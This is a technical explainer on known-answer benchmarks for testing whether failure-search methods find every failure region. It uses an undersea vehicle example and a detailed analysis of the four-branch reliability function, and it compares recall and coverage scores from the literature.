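# Benchmark problems with known failure regions: testing whether a search finds them all

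## Why test a search method on failures that are already known?

A known-answer benchmark is a test problem whose designers know where every failure lies before any search begins. Engineers use these benchmarks to judge search methods, which are programs that run a vehicle, a weapon or a piece of software (the system under test) through simulated scenarios to find the ones in which it fails. A search on a real simulator returns a list of failures, but nobody can tell how much is missing from it, whereas on a benchmark anyone can compare the list with the known failures.

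### An undersea vehicle with two groups of failures

In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) generated 40,000 simulated scenarios in which a small unmanned undersea vehicle must survey a patch of water, avoid obstacles and reach a recovery point before its fuel runs out. Mullins varied the start time, the position of an obstacle and the position of a no-go area, and ran each scenario ten times. The start time determines the tidal current, which peaks in the simulation between two and three in the morning. A vehicle that starts during that hour calculates that it lacks the fuel to overcome the current and turns back before it reaches the survey area. In other scenarios, the vehicle hits an obstacle or strays into the no-go area.

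To introduce the vocabulary, we can simplify this mission so that the test team varies only the start time and the obstacle's east and north coordinates. Suppose the failures fall into two groups. In one, the vehicle starts near the peak of the tide with the obstacle across its outward route, and the detour uses more fuel than the vehicle can spare. In the other, the vehicle starts in slack water and hits the obstacle close to the recovery point on its way home. Every scenario between the two groups passes.

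The scenario parameters are the start time and the two coordinates. They define the search space, in which each point is one complete test. A performance function, g, scores each scenario. For this vehicle, g could be the smaller of two suitably scaled margins: the fuel left at the end of the mission, and the closest distance to the obstacle minus a safety distance. The system fails where g is zero or less and passes where g is positive. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) uses the same convention. Some authors use the opposite sign, and multiplying their functions by −1 converts them. The boundary g = 0, between passing and failing scenarios, is called the limit state.

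A failure region is a group of failing scenarios separated from all other failing scenarios. Either no continuous path of failures connects the group to the others, or the connecting paths have negligible probability. The simplified vehicle has two regions, but the number of regions need not equal the number of causes. If the tide were strong enough to turn the vehicle back wherever the obstacle lay, the early-morning failures would fill a slab across the whole search space. If the collision failures connected to that slab, the two causes would share one region.

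Some scenarios are also likelier than others. The operating distribution, f, describes how often the team expects each combination of parameters to occur in service; perhaps most missions will start in daylight. The failure probability is the chance that a scenario drawn from that distribution fails:

P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all scenarios x with g(x) ≤ 0

Computing this integral, or even finding the regions it covers, is hard because each value of g requires a simulator run. Mullins notes that a simulated mission may last several hours and that some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five parameters in the full undersea study would take 100,000 runs, even without repeats.

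Test teams therefore use an adaptive sampler, a search method that chooses the next scenario based on the results so far. Many adaptive samplers rely on a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of g that is fitted to the completed runs and quick to compute. After thirty runs of the undersea vehicle, the surrogate might predict low values of g around two in the morning, and the sampler would direct its next runs there. This is efficient, but a sampler that spends too many runs refining what it has already found can map the tidal failures in detail and never place an obstacle beside the recovery point.

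### The missing denominator

Suppose a search on a real simulator reports two failure regions. Region recall, the number of regions found divided by the number that exist, would measure how complete that result is. Recall is 100 percent if the system has two regions and 25 percent if it has eight, but nobody knows how many it has, so recall can't be calculated.

In software testing generally, the shape, size and location of a program's failure regions are fixed once the code is written, but testers do not know them before testing, as *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) notes. Listing the possible kinds of failure does not help either, because a system with only two kinds of outcome could still have an unlimited number of boundaries between them if its behavior is periodic (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for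 Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, 2017).

When test teams don't know all the failure regions, they can't measure recall, so they use several substitutes. For example, they can keep searching until no new regions appear, but that happens both when the search has found every region and when it is stuck.

A team can also sample at random from the operating distribution. If 3,000 independent draws produce no failure outside the regions already on the list, the team can be about 95 percent confident that the undiscovered failures have a total probability below one in a thousand, since 0.999^3,000 is roughly 0.05. This bound is useful for judging risk, but it doesn't show how many failure regions remain undiscovered.

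A third option is to measure how evenly the tests fill the search space. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) discusses several such measures for judging when testing is complete. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Low dispersion rules out large undiscovered failure regions but not small ones, and keeping it low takes far more tests as the number of parameters grows.

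There is also some direct evidence that covering more of the search space is a poor substitute for finding failures. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) seeded faults in a simulated car and raised the share of driving situations covered by its tests from 38 to 68 percent. Coverage correlated only weakly with the proportion of test runs that found a fault. This was a single case study of a simple simulated car, so the result may not hold for other systems. The researchers could compare coverage with fault detection only because they had seeded the faults themselves.

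A known-answer benchmark supplies the denominator by construction. A very small one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and this performance function:

g(x₁, x₂) = min(3 − x₁, 4 + x₁)

The system fails in two regions, where x₁ is at least 3 and where x₁ is at most −4, with a wide band of passing scenarios between them. Under the normal distribution, the regions have probabilities of 0.00135 and 0.0000317, respectively. The second input has no effect, which a search must discover for itself. The problem is unlike a real system such as a submarine, but because both regions are known, an evaluator can say for certain that a search that returns only one has a recall of one half. Each evaluation also takes almost no computation, so the evaluator can repeat the search a thousand times from different random starting points and report how often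 it misses a region, which would take too much computation on most simulators.

Published benchmarks make the task harder by curving the limit state or adding failure regions, as the four-branch function does. Designers can similarly plant known failures in simulated scenarios.

### Finding one failure, estimating a probability, finding every region

Research on failure search mixes three goals, and a method that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

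Falsification means finding any one scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. It is the usual goal of researchers who test control systems and other cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They often write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A robustness score measures how far a simulated run is from violating the requirement, and an optimizer lowers that score until it finds a violation. For the undersea vehicle, one mission that turns back at two in the morning would be enough to falsify the requirement. Such methods tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation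 for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

The central task of structural reliability, a branch of engineering, is to estimate how likely a beam, pipe or other structure is to fail when its loads and material strengths are uncertain. One long-established family of methods approximates the boundary between safety and failure (the limit state) near the most probable failing scenario (the design point). Moustapha and colleagues report that these methods have severe limitations when a structure can fail in several ways. An approximation around one point gives little information about failure regions elsewhere. Monte Carlo simulation, which draws scenarios at random and counts the failures, does not have this weakness but converges very slowly. Even the more advanced simulation methods need on the order of 1,000 to 10,000 model runs.

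That cost led the field to surrogate models. In the scheme Moustapha and colleagues describe, the analyst starts with a few tens of runs, fits a surrogate, uses it to estimate the failure probability, and checks whether the estimate has converged. If it has not, the method selects another run that should improve the surrogate and repeats the process. The probability integral depends only on the sign of g, so the surrogate does not have to be accurate everywhere.

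People who test autonomous vehicles care about finding every failure region. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) describe a tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that helps engineers choose a small number of informative field tests, because trials in the water are expensive. They write that earlier searches looked only for collisions, whereas their tool looks for a variety of behaviors. Mullins writes in a dissertation that the aim is to discover all possible performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. A search that found every boundary between passing and failing would also find every failure region.

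*LAMBDA* (2024), a paper on automated driving, sets a similar goal. It defines a "Black-Box Coverage problem", in which a search must cover the whole set of scenarios that satisfy a criticality condition. On a two-input mathematical function called Holder-Table, its algorithm reached 95 percent coverage 33 times faster than random search. Measuring that coverage requires knowing the full set of inputs that satisfy the condition.

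The goals are easy to confuse because one computation can serve several of them. Corso and colleagues define three tasks for safety validation: falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability accomplishes all three, since the estimator finds failures as it runs and can then identify the most likely one. The argument is sound for those tasks, but they don't include finding every failure region.

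A method can estimate the failure probability accurately and still miss half of the failure regions, as the two-region function above shows. The function's total failure probability is 0.00138. A method that finds only the region where x₁ is at least 3 will report 0.00135, which is 2.3 percent too low. That error is smaller than the standard error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate from a million runs.

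How much a missed failure region matters depends on what the team needs. A certifier who trusts the operating distribution can reasonably ignore a region with a probability of one in a billion, and runs spent looking for it may be wasted. An engineer repairing the vehicle still needs to know about such a region, because a better fuel estimate will not stop the vehicle from hitting obstacles near the recovery point. The operating distribution may also be wrong. If the team assumed daylight missions and the operator sends the vehicle out at night, a region that was assigned almost no probability could account for most failures in service.

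### Benchmarks inherited from structural reliability

Most of the mathematical functions used as known-answer benchmarks were built for estimating failure probability. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis*, a catalogue that accompanies a Python library, lists eleven, most from papers published between 1990 and 2018. They include models of a cantilever beam, a cracked pipe and a speed reducer shaft, as well as purely geometric shapes. Eight have only two inputs. The catalogue describes the task as estimating the failure probability accurately with as few evaluations as possible. Moustapha and colleagues had the same purpose when they compared 39 search strategies on 20 benchmark problems, running more than 12,000 reliability analyses.

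These benchmarks may have developed around estimation because an estimate is harder to check than a failure. Anyone can confirm a failing scenario by running it again, so falsification doesn't require a known answer. An estimated probability has to be checked against the true value, so structural engineers needed problems with known answers from early on. They could compute those answers by brute force by using formulas that take almost no computing time to evaluate.

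Teams that want to measure region recall can borrow these functions, but the published answer is often a single probability, so they must work out the number and location of the regions from the formula. They can also design their own functions, as Mullins and colleagues did in 2017. They used artificial peaks, cliffs and plateaus to imitate the behavior of an autonomous vehicle before moving to an undersea simulation.

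It is not obvious that such imitations are good enough. A designer chooses where to plant a failure, often in a formula with two inputs that always returns the same score for the same inputs. In one of Mullins's scenarios, by contrast, the undersea vehicle had an even chance of returning safely or hitting an obstacle on the way home, because small errors in its estimate of its own position changed when it turned back. A real simulator may combine this kind of randomness with many more parameters and abrupt jumps in performance. The value of known-answer benchmarks therefore depends on whether a search that finds planted failures also finds those that nobody planted, which is an empirical question.

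## What does the four-branch function test?

The four-branch function is a formula with two inputs and four groups of failures, and structural engineers have used it as a benchmark since the 1990s. It suits a first test of region recall because an evaluator can calculate the location and probability of every failure region. These calculations also reveal errors in the published answers and show that the function has four failure regions only under one definition of a region.

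### The formula and its versions

UQTestFuns' *Four-branch Function* gives the performance function as the smallest of four expressions:

g(x₁, x₂) = min(b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄), where

b₁ = 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2

b₂ = 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2

b₃ = (x₁ − x₂) + p

b₄ = (x₂ − x₁) + p

The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and p is a constant. The formula describes a series system with four components, which fails if any one of them fails. The undersea vehicle that fails by running short of fuel or by hitting an obstacle has the same structure with two components.

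According to UQTestFuns, the four-branch function comes from *Hyperspace Division Method for Structural Reliability* (Katsuki and Frangopol, 1994), which presents a way to compute failure probabilities by dividing the input space radially. Many later authors credit the function to Waarts, who used it in a doctoral thesis at Delft, *Structural reliability using Finite Element Analysis* (2000). Echard, Gayton and Lemaire used it in 2011 to test AK-MCS, a method that combines a surrogate model with Monte Carlo simulation. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026), which extends that method, uses the function as its first two-input example.

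Two values of p are in common use. Katsuki and Frangopol's is 3.5√2, or about 4.95. The other is 6/√2, or about 4.24, which UQTestFuns uses as its default and attributes to a 2005 paper by Schueremans and Van Gemert. Many papers write p as k/√2 and report k = 7 or k = 6, which give the same two values because 7/√2 equals 3.5√2. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, mentions that some authors use 11. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) differs further, with a search box from −8 to 8 and two different failure thresholds, which give failure probabilities of 0.0231 and 0.00071. Because the name alone does not identify the problem, results from different papers are comparable only if the constants match.

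### The size of each region

The geometry becomes simple after a rotation by 45 degrees. Let

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Rotating two independent standard normal variables produces two more, so u and v have the same distribution as the original inputs. Because x₁ − x₂ equals √2·v, the term 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² becomes 0.2v². The first two branches then fail where

|u| ≥ 3 + 0.2v²

and the other two fail where |v| ≥ p/√2, which is 3 for the default version and 3.5 for the original. The passing scenarios form a four-sided patch around the origin. Two of its sides are straight lines, and the other two are parabolas that curve away from the origin.

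Each straight region is a half-plane, so its probability is the tail probability of a single normal variable. This is Φ(−3) = 0.00135 in the default version and Φ(−3.5) = 0.000233 in the original, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

A curved region takes one more step. For a fixed v, the chance that u lies beyond the parabola is Φ(−(3 + 0.2v²)). This is 0.00135 at v = 0, but only 0.00069 at v = 1 and 0.00007 at v = 2. Averaging over all values of v, weighted by the normal density φ(v), gives the probability of the region:

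∫ φ(v) Φ(−(3 + 0.2v²)) dv = 0.000879

The constant p does not appear in this integral, so the curved regions are the same in both versions.

| | p = 6/√2 (default) | p = 3.5√2 (original) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from origin to each curved region | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from origin to each straight region | 3 | 3.5 |
| Probability of each curved region | 0.000879 | 0.000879 |
| Probability of each straight region | 0.001350 | 0.000233 |
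| Total failure probability | 0.004457 | 0.002223 |

Each total is the sum of the regions' probabilities, because the probability of overlap is about 1.5 in a billion in the default version and less in the original.

Grooteman (2011), in *An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural reliability*, describes the default version as having "four equally significant design points". The design points are all at distance 3 from the origin, but the regions behind them are not equally probable. A straight region holds about one and a half times as much probability as a curved one, because the parabola bends away from the origin and leaves more passing scenarios on either side of its design point. In the original version, each curved region is almost four times as probable as a straight one. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning and global sensitivity*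 (2023) accordingly reports that the curved branches contribute most to failure. Random sampling is therefore most likely to miss the curved regions in the default version and the straight regions in the original.

### Checking the published answers

These values make it possible to check the reference answers that other researchers rely on. For the default version, UQTestFuns lists two Monte Carlo estimates, 0.004460 from 100 million runs and 0.004416 from one million. Both agree with 0.004457 to within their noise, but the noise figures beside them appear to be swapped. The coefficient of variation of a Monte Carlo estimate, which is its standard error divided by the estimate itself, is

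√((1 − P)/(N·P))

for N runs. With P = 0.00446 this comes to 1.5 percent for a million runs and 0.15 percent for 100 million. UQTestFuns has 1.5 percent beside the larger sample and 0.15 percent beside the smaller.

The reference probability for the original version has a different problem, probably a rounding error. UQTestFuns lists 0.002185961 twice, once as an analytical result and once as the result of 100,000 Monte Carlo runs. Counting failures among 100,000 runs can only produce a multiple of 0.00001, so the second figure can't be a raw estimate. Both figures equal Φ(−2.85) to the last digit. Someone probably rounded a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P), to two decimals and then converted it back into a probability. At this level, a change of 0.01 in the index changes the probability by about 3 percent. The correct total is 0.00222, with an index of 2.84, as the sum above shows and Vořechovský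 also reports.

An error of 2 percent is harmless for most purposes, but the catalogue gives seven digits, far more than the number's accuracy justifies, and this could mislead an evaluator looking for a small missing region. Small reference samples carry a similar risk. *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection* (2015) used 100,000 random samples as its reference for the function and counted 234 failures, while the exact probability predicts 222, give or take 15. One straight region accounts for only about 23 failures.

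Problem RP55 in rprepo's *Reliability problems*, a public collection, has a larger discrepancy. It also combines two curved and two straight components, with inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The entry lists a failure probability of 0.36 and a reliability index of −0.15, but that index corresponds to a probability of 0.56. Integrating the printed formula also gives 0.56. An evaluator who used 0.36 as the reference would mark a correct search as badly wrong.

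### Reading missed regions off a wrong total

If a method reports only a failure probability, the known region probabilities can show which regions it probably found. Each combination of missed regions leaves a different total:

| Regions missed | Total, p = 6/√2 | Total, p = 3.5√2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00446 | 0.00222 |
| One curved | 0.00358 | 0.00134 |
| One straight | 0.00311 | 0.00199 |
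| Both curved | 0.00270 | 0.00047 |
| One of each | 0.00223 | 0.00111 |
| Both straight | 0.00176 | 0.00176 |
| All but one straight | 0.00135 | 0.00023 |
| All but one curved | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |

The first-order reliability method (FORM) searches for a design point, replaces the limit state with a straight line through it, and reports Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the point. The second-order method (SORM) also accounts for the curvature of the limit state there. The oldest published results are from Waarts. For the original version of the function, UQTestFuns lists them as 0.0002326 for FORM and 0.000874 for SORM.

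The FORM result is the probability of one straight region. The search settled on one of the two less probable regions, at distance 3.5 instead of 3, so it reported about a tenth of the true failure probability. The SORM result, about 40 percent of the total, matches the probability of one curved region apart from the same kind of rounding as before, since 0.000874 is Φ(−3.13). Each method accurately estimated the probability of one region but left out the other three. Importance sampling, which concentrates random draws where failures seem likely, also tends to fail on this function, according to *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap* (2017).

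An evaluator who uses the reference value for the wrong version can mistake a method that found half the regions for one that found them all. In the default version, a method that misses one region of each type gives a failure probability of 0.00223. By coincidence, the full failure probability for the original version is 0.00222, and *AK-MCS-C2* gives it as 0.00223.

The table also assumes that the method correctly estimates the probability of each region it finds. FORM does this for a straight region, but for a curved one it gives 0.00135 instead of 0.00088. In the default version, a FORM result of 0.00135 could therefore come from any of the four regions. FORM's error is larger in another of Vořechovský's test problems, where the limit state is a wavy circle with seven design points, all at distance 3. The total failure probability is 0.00258. FORM finds one of the seven points and gives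 0.00135, about half the total, although the region it found holds only a seventh.

An error in the surrogate model can also hide a missed region. While a search is running, the model may label passing scenarios as failures, which inflates the total. In *AK-MCS-C2*'s tests of the default version, the estimates from several search strategies rose to about 0.0055 after a dozen added runs, then settled near the correct value. That 23 percent overshoot is slightly larger than the 20 percent that a missing curved region would remove. A correct total partway through a search is therefore weak evidence that the search has found every failure region.

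Noise also limits the diagnosis. Grooteman stopped each search once the relative error was below about 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is reasonable for most engineering estimates. But missing one curved region in the default version also makes the total 20 percent too low, so at that tolerance a low total might reflect either a missing region or chance. Grooteman's own estimate was 8 percent too high, which gives no sign of a missing region.

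Vořechovský collected 21 estimates for the original version, published between 2000 and 2022, that range from 0.00213 to 0.00231. Missing even one straight region would give 0.00199, so all 21 appear to come from methods that found all four regions, although in two cases the reported noise is large enough to hide a missing straight region. Even so, the function evidently no longer distinguishes much between published methods by their recall.

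The four-branch function may still reveal differences in how often methods miss a region, but papers tend to report averages, which conceal occasional misses. If one search in fifty misses a straight region in the original version, the average estimate of the total failure probability falls by only 0.2 percent. *AK-MCS-C2* summarizes 50 repetitions by their median and the middle half of the results, and a dozen of those searches could miss a region without changing either much. To measure recall, an evaluator has to check each search separately and record the regions in which it found at least one failure point.

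### One region or four?

The function's failures form a single connected region in the whole plane, although authors routinely describe them as four regions. *Using the Waarts four-branch serial system*, a documentation page for the open-source statistics library OpenTURNS, plots the function in a box from −5 to 5. The failures occupy four separate areas within that box and join outside it.

The parabola u = 3 + 0.2v² moves outward as v moves away from 0, until it meets the straight boundary. In the default version, they meet at v = −3, where u = 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.8. By symmetry, there are four such corners. Beyond each one, a curved region and a straight region overlap, so a path can circle the passing scenarios without leaving the failures. Under the strict definition, in which two failures belong to the same region if any continuous path of failures joins them, the function has one ring-shaped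 failure region.

In the original coordinates, the corner at u = 4.8 and v = −3 lies at x₁ = 1.27 and x₂ = 5.52, just outside the plotted box. Widening the box to −6 to 6 would therefore reduce the strict count from four regions to one. In the original version of the function, that corner is at x₁ = 1.38 and x₂ = 6.33, so the wider box would still contain four regions. A box from −8 to 8 contains a single region in either version.

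The practical definition ignores connections that are too improbable to matter, so that a method's recall doesn't depend on the margins of a plot. Any path of failures from one design point to the next must pass through a corner region at least 5.66 from the origin, where the probability density is about a hundred-thousandth of its value at the design points. A random sample would almost never contain a scenario there. Vořechovský found that small sets of runs misclassified these corners, but this did not harm the probability estimate from sampling that concentrated on the likelier scenarios.

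An evaluator can make the practical definition precise by choosing a radius, discarding every scenario farther from the origin, and counting the pieces that remain. In the default version, any radius between 3 and 5.66 gives four regions. In the original, a radius between 3 and 3.5 gives two because it excludes the straight regions, and a radius between 3.5 and 6.48 gives four. A radius of 5 gives the expected four regions in both versions and excludes about four scenarios in a million.

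Other functions, such as the wavy circle, are less clear-cut. Its failures also form a single ring under the strict definition, but Vořechovský describes it as having seven failure regions. The connections between them lie at a distance of 5, where the density is about 1/3,000 of its value at the design points, and whether that is negligible is a matter of judgment. A radius of 5.5 would merge all seven regions but leave the four-branch function with four. A search that finds only one of the four branches has a recall of 100 percent under the strict definition and 25 percent under the practical one, so the evaluator should fix the radius before running any search.

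### What the function leaves out

The four-branch function is an easy test of whether a search finds every failure region. It has only two inputs, so a search can cover the plausible part of the space thoroughly, and even 5,000 random draws will hit all four regions of the default version about 97 percent of the time. The same inputs always return the same score, so a failure can't be a fluke. The regions also differ little in probability. The most probable region is 1.5 times as probable as the least in the default version and 3.8 times in the original, compared with 43 times in the simple two-region function introduced earlier. The version with 11 in place of 7 would be a much harder test of recall, because each straight region has a probability of only about 2 in 100 million, but missing those regions would barely change a method's estimate of the total failure probability.

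Symmetry also makes the failure regions easier to find, because reversing the sign of u or v leaves g unchanged. A search that tried the mirror image of each failure would find the opposite region at once. Because the two inputs are equally important, the function cannot test whether a search recognizes an input that has no effect.

The function's shape is ideal for directional sampling, which picks random directions from the origin and looks along each one for the point where failure begins. Every straight line outward from the origin crosses from passing to failing exactly once. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) warns that directional sampling is especially suited to such limit states and should not be expected to do as well in general. Grooteman's results support the warning. Basic directional sampling needed 448 runs on the four-branch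 function, whose failure regions are spread evenly around the origin, but 999 on a single curved branch, placed at distance 2.5 to give a similar failure probability of 0.00416.

The score also guides a search well. It is 3 at the origin and falls steadily toward either curved region. Toward a straight region in the default version, it rises only slightly, to 3.12, before falling. The shape of the failure set is easy to learn even without a graded score. When Vořechovský gave the search only a pass or fail for each run, the estimates were still accurate after about 80 runs.

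The four failure regions of the four-branch function all extend outward without limit, so a search that goes far enough in any direction will meet a failure. A small pocket of failures surrounded by passing scenarios is much easier to overlook. In *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023) present a method that divides the input space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with completed runs at the corners. They acknowledge that the method may miss such a pocket, because it treats a triangle as safe throughout if all three corners pass. The four-branch function has no pockets, so it cannot reveal this weakness.

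Finally, evaluators differ in how much of the formula they reveal to the search. A search that receives only g has to discover that there are four branches. Grooteman's method receives the values of all four and fits a separate approximation to each, and the method in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning and global sensitivity* starts with five runs for each branch, so neither has to discover how many components can fail. This is a fair test for a simulator that reports its fuel margin and its obstacle margin separately, but it provides little evidence of whether a search could find a type of failure for which nobody had defined a margin.

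## How is recall scored?

A search on the four-branch function returns a list of scenarios with their scores. To measure recall from that list, an evaluator has to decide how much each failure region counts and what qualifies as finding one. These choices can change the measured recall more than switching search methods would.

### One result, three scores

Suppose a benchmark has a failure probability of 0.001, with 95 percent of it (0.00095) in a larger region and 5 percent (0.00005) in a smaller one. A search finds the larger region, estimates its probability correctly and never samples the smaller one.

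Region recall gives every region the same weight:

R = regions found / regions that exist = 1/2 = 50 percent

Probability-weighted recall counts each region by its probability, pᵢ:

W = (sum of pᵢ over the regions found) / (sum of pᵢ over all regions) = 0.00095/0.001 = 95 percent

The relative error in failure probability compares the search's estimate, P̂, with the true value, P:

E = |P̂ − P| / P = |0.00095 − 0.001| / 0.001 = 5 percent

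The weighted recall and the error add up to 100 percent here only because the search estimated the larger region's probability exactly. If it had overestimated that probability by 5 percent, it would have reported 0.0009975, an error of 0.25 percent, while still missing the smaller region.

A certifier with a limit on the total risk can use the error in failure probability, while an engineer who has to repair every fault needs region recall. But region recall weights all regions equally, so a search that found only the smaller region would also score 50 percent, despite missing nearly all of the failure probability.

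Weighted recall suits a team that wants to remove most of the risk with a limited repair budget, if it trusts the operating distribution. If actual use makes the smaller region ten times as likely as the team assumed, the weighted recall of a search that found only the larger region drops from 95 to 66 percent. Weighted recall also gives little credit for finding rare failures. Random sampling needs about 3,200 draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting the larger region and about 60,000 for the smaller one, but finding the smaller one adds only five points to weighted recall.

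### Scoring the boundary

Mullins's search algorithms look for performance boundaries, so Mullins scores them by how well their samples cover boundaries that the designer already knows. A scenario belongs to the band around a boundary if another scenario within a distance D has a different outcome, such as a failure instead of a pass. A point in the band counts as sampled if a completed run within D of it also lies in the band. The search should make the sampled volume as large as possible for the smallest possible D.

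The working definitions put fixed distances on this idea. In the 2017 article, Mullins and colleagues use three scores:

- Boundary coverage is the percentage of the known boundary that has a sample within 1 percent.
- Precision is the percentage of all samples that lie within 5 percent of a known boundary.
- Convergence is the number of samples needed to reach 90 percent coverage of all known boundaries.

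The allowed distance varies between publications, so a precision figure means little unless the distance is reported with it. In 2019, Mullins and colleagues counted a sample toward precision if it lay within 0.01 units of the true boundary, while the dissertation's tests with random noise accepted anything within 0.1.

Precision measures how well a search avoids wasting runs, but not which boundaries it finds. In the two-region example, a search that put every run on the edge of the larger region would have a precision of 100 percent but miss the smaller region. Precision can also fall when a search behaves well. Mullins found that precision on a two-input function began to worsen once coverage reached 100 percent, because the algorithms had saturated the boundaries and were exploring the rest of the space.

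Piling up samples in one place doesn't raise coverage, but coverage weights each region by the size of its boundary. If one circular failure region has ten times the radius of another, the smaller circle has 9 percent of their total boundary. With three parameters the circles become spheres, and the smaller one has 1 percent of the total surface. With six parameters its share is about one in 100,000. A search could miss that region altogether and still have a coverage of more than 99.9 percent.

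The score also depends heavily on the distance allowed. If n samples fall uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 1, the expected share of the boundary with a sample within r is approximately

1 − (1 − πr²)ⁿ

With 1,000 samples and r = 0.01, this is 27 percent. The regions around evenly spread samples overlap less and can cover about 31 percent. The dissertation lists 31.7 percent for a Sobol sequence, a standard way to spread samples evenly. For 3,000 samples with three inputs, it lists 1.31 percent, and the same calculation gives 1.26 percent. The coverage figures are therefore consistent with a distance of 0.01.

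The convergence figures do not fit a distance of 0.01. The Sobol sequence is listed as reaching 90 percent coverage of a two-input function after 1,100 samples, but at that distance, that many evenly spread samples can cover only about 35 percent. Mullins probably used a larger distance for convergence. For three of the four methods, the precision, coverage and running time listed for one two-input function are also almost identical to those for the other. This looks like a copying error, although the convergence figures differ. Mullins's nearest-neighbor method leads or ties on precision, coverage and convergence throughout, so the ranking may well hold, but the absolute values are unsafe to reuse.

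None of these scores works without a known boundary, and Mullins had to drop them for the undersea vehicle.

### Distance from a reference set

Where no formula gives the boundary, an evaluator can collect a large reference set of failures and measure how close the search came to each one. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, do this with a score they call Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). They lay a regular grid over the search space, run the system at every grid point and keep the points that fail. For each reference failure z in this set Z, they find the distance d(z) to the nearest failure that the search found. The general formula is

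CID = (1/|Z|) · (Σ d(z)^q)^(1/q)

where |Z| is the number of reference failures. Sorokin and colleagues set q to 1, which makes CID the average distance. Zero means that the search found every reference failure, and lower is better. (With q = 2, the formula as printed has a flaw: a reference set four times as dense halves the score, even if the search is no better.)

The paper illustrates CID with two failure regions in a unit square and a grid step of 0.1. A search that covers both regions well has a CID of 0.084, one that finds a handful of failures in each has 0.163, and one that covers one region well but misses the other has 0.237. This ranking is sensible, but a CID of 0.237 doesn't show that a region was missed, because thin sampling everywhere could produce the same value.

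Because CID is an average, it can also hide the fact that a search missed a small region. If 5 percent of the reference failures lie in a missed region, and each is half the width of the search space from the nearest failure found, they add only 0.025 to the score. A missed region close to a found one adds even less. CID is therefore best for judging whether a search spread its failures through the whole failing area, which matters when a team wants varied examples for diagnosing causes.

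A reference set can miss failure regions. Sorokin and colleagues show that the error in CID shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing if the grid has at least one point in every region. But a region narrower than the spacing may contain no grid points, and a search then scores no better for finding it than for missing it. A finer grid would prevent this but soon becomes impractical, so they advise against using CID as a general-purpose score.

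Nearest neighbors offer another way to use a reference set. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, train a generative model to produce collisions at a road intersection and compare its output with collisions from long Monte Carlo runs. Their scores include density and coverage, which other researchers developed for judging image generators. Around each of the N reference failures, the evaluator draws a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set. With M generated samples, the usual definitions are

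density = (1/(kM)) · (number of times a generated sample falls inside a ball, counting every ball it falls in)

coverage = (number of balls that contain at least one generated sample) / N

Density measures how typical the generated failures are, and it can exceed 1 if they crowd into the most common kinds. Coverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the variety of failures they capture. In the 95/5 example, a search that samples the larger region faithfully but never enters the smaller one would have a density of about 1, the same as a search that samples both. Its coverage could not exceed about 0.95.

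Nearest-neighbor coverage thus behaves like probability-weighted recall when the reference failures are drawn from the operating distribution. If they came from a grid, it would weight regions by volume instead. Monte Carlo reference sets can also miss failure regions. The smallest set that Wang and colleagues collected has 1,017 failures, so a region with a thousandth of the failure probability has a 36 percent chance of being absent from it.

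### What counts as finding a region?

The simplest rule counts a region as found once the search has run one failing scenario inside it. This is enough when the same inputs always give the same score, but it is too lenient for a noisy simulator. If 1 percent of the runs that should pass fail by chance, a search that makes 1,000 such runs will record about ten spurious failures, and some may land near a region the search never reached.

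Requiring several failing runs in each region guards against flukes, but it lowers recall, perhaps enough to reverse an evaluator's view of the method. With 1,000 random samples from the operating distribution, average recall on the default four-branch function is 66 percent if one failure in a region counts as a hit and 11 percent if three are required.

An even stricter rule requires the search to map the region's boundary, for instance by placing samples so that 90 percent of the boundary lies within a set distance of one. Mapping can also be done separately, after the search finds a region. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* proposes a strategy called Search for Boundary, which starts from a single failing test and works out how far the failures extend around it. The strategy relies on the observation that the neighbors of a failing input usually fail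 too. One hit in each region is enough if a team plans to map the regions afterward, but the team needs the boundary to set operating limits, such as the strongest current in which the vehicle may start.

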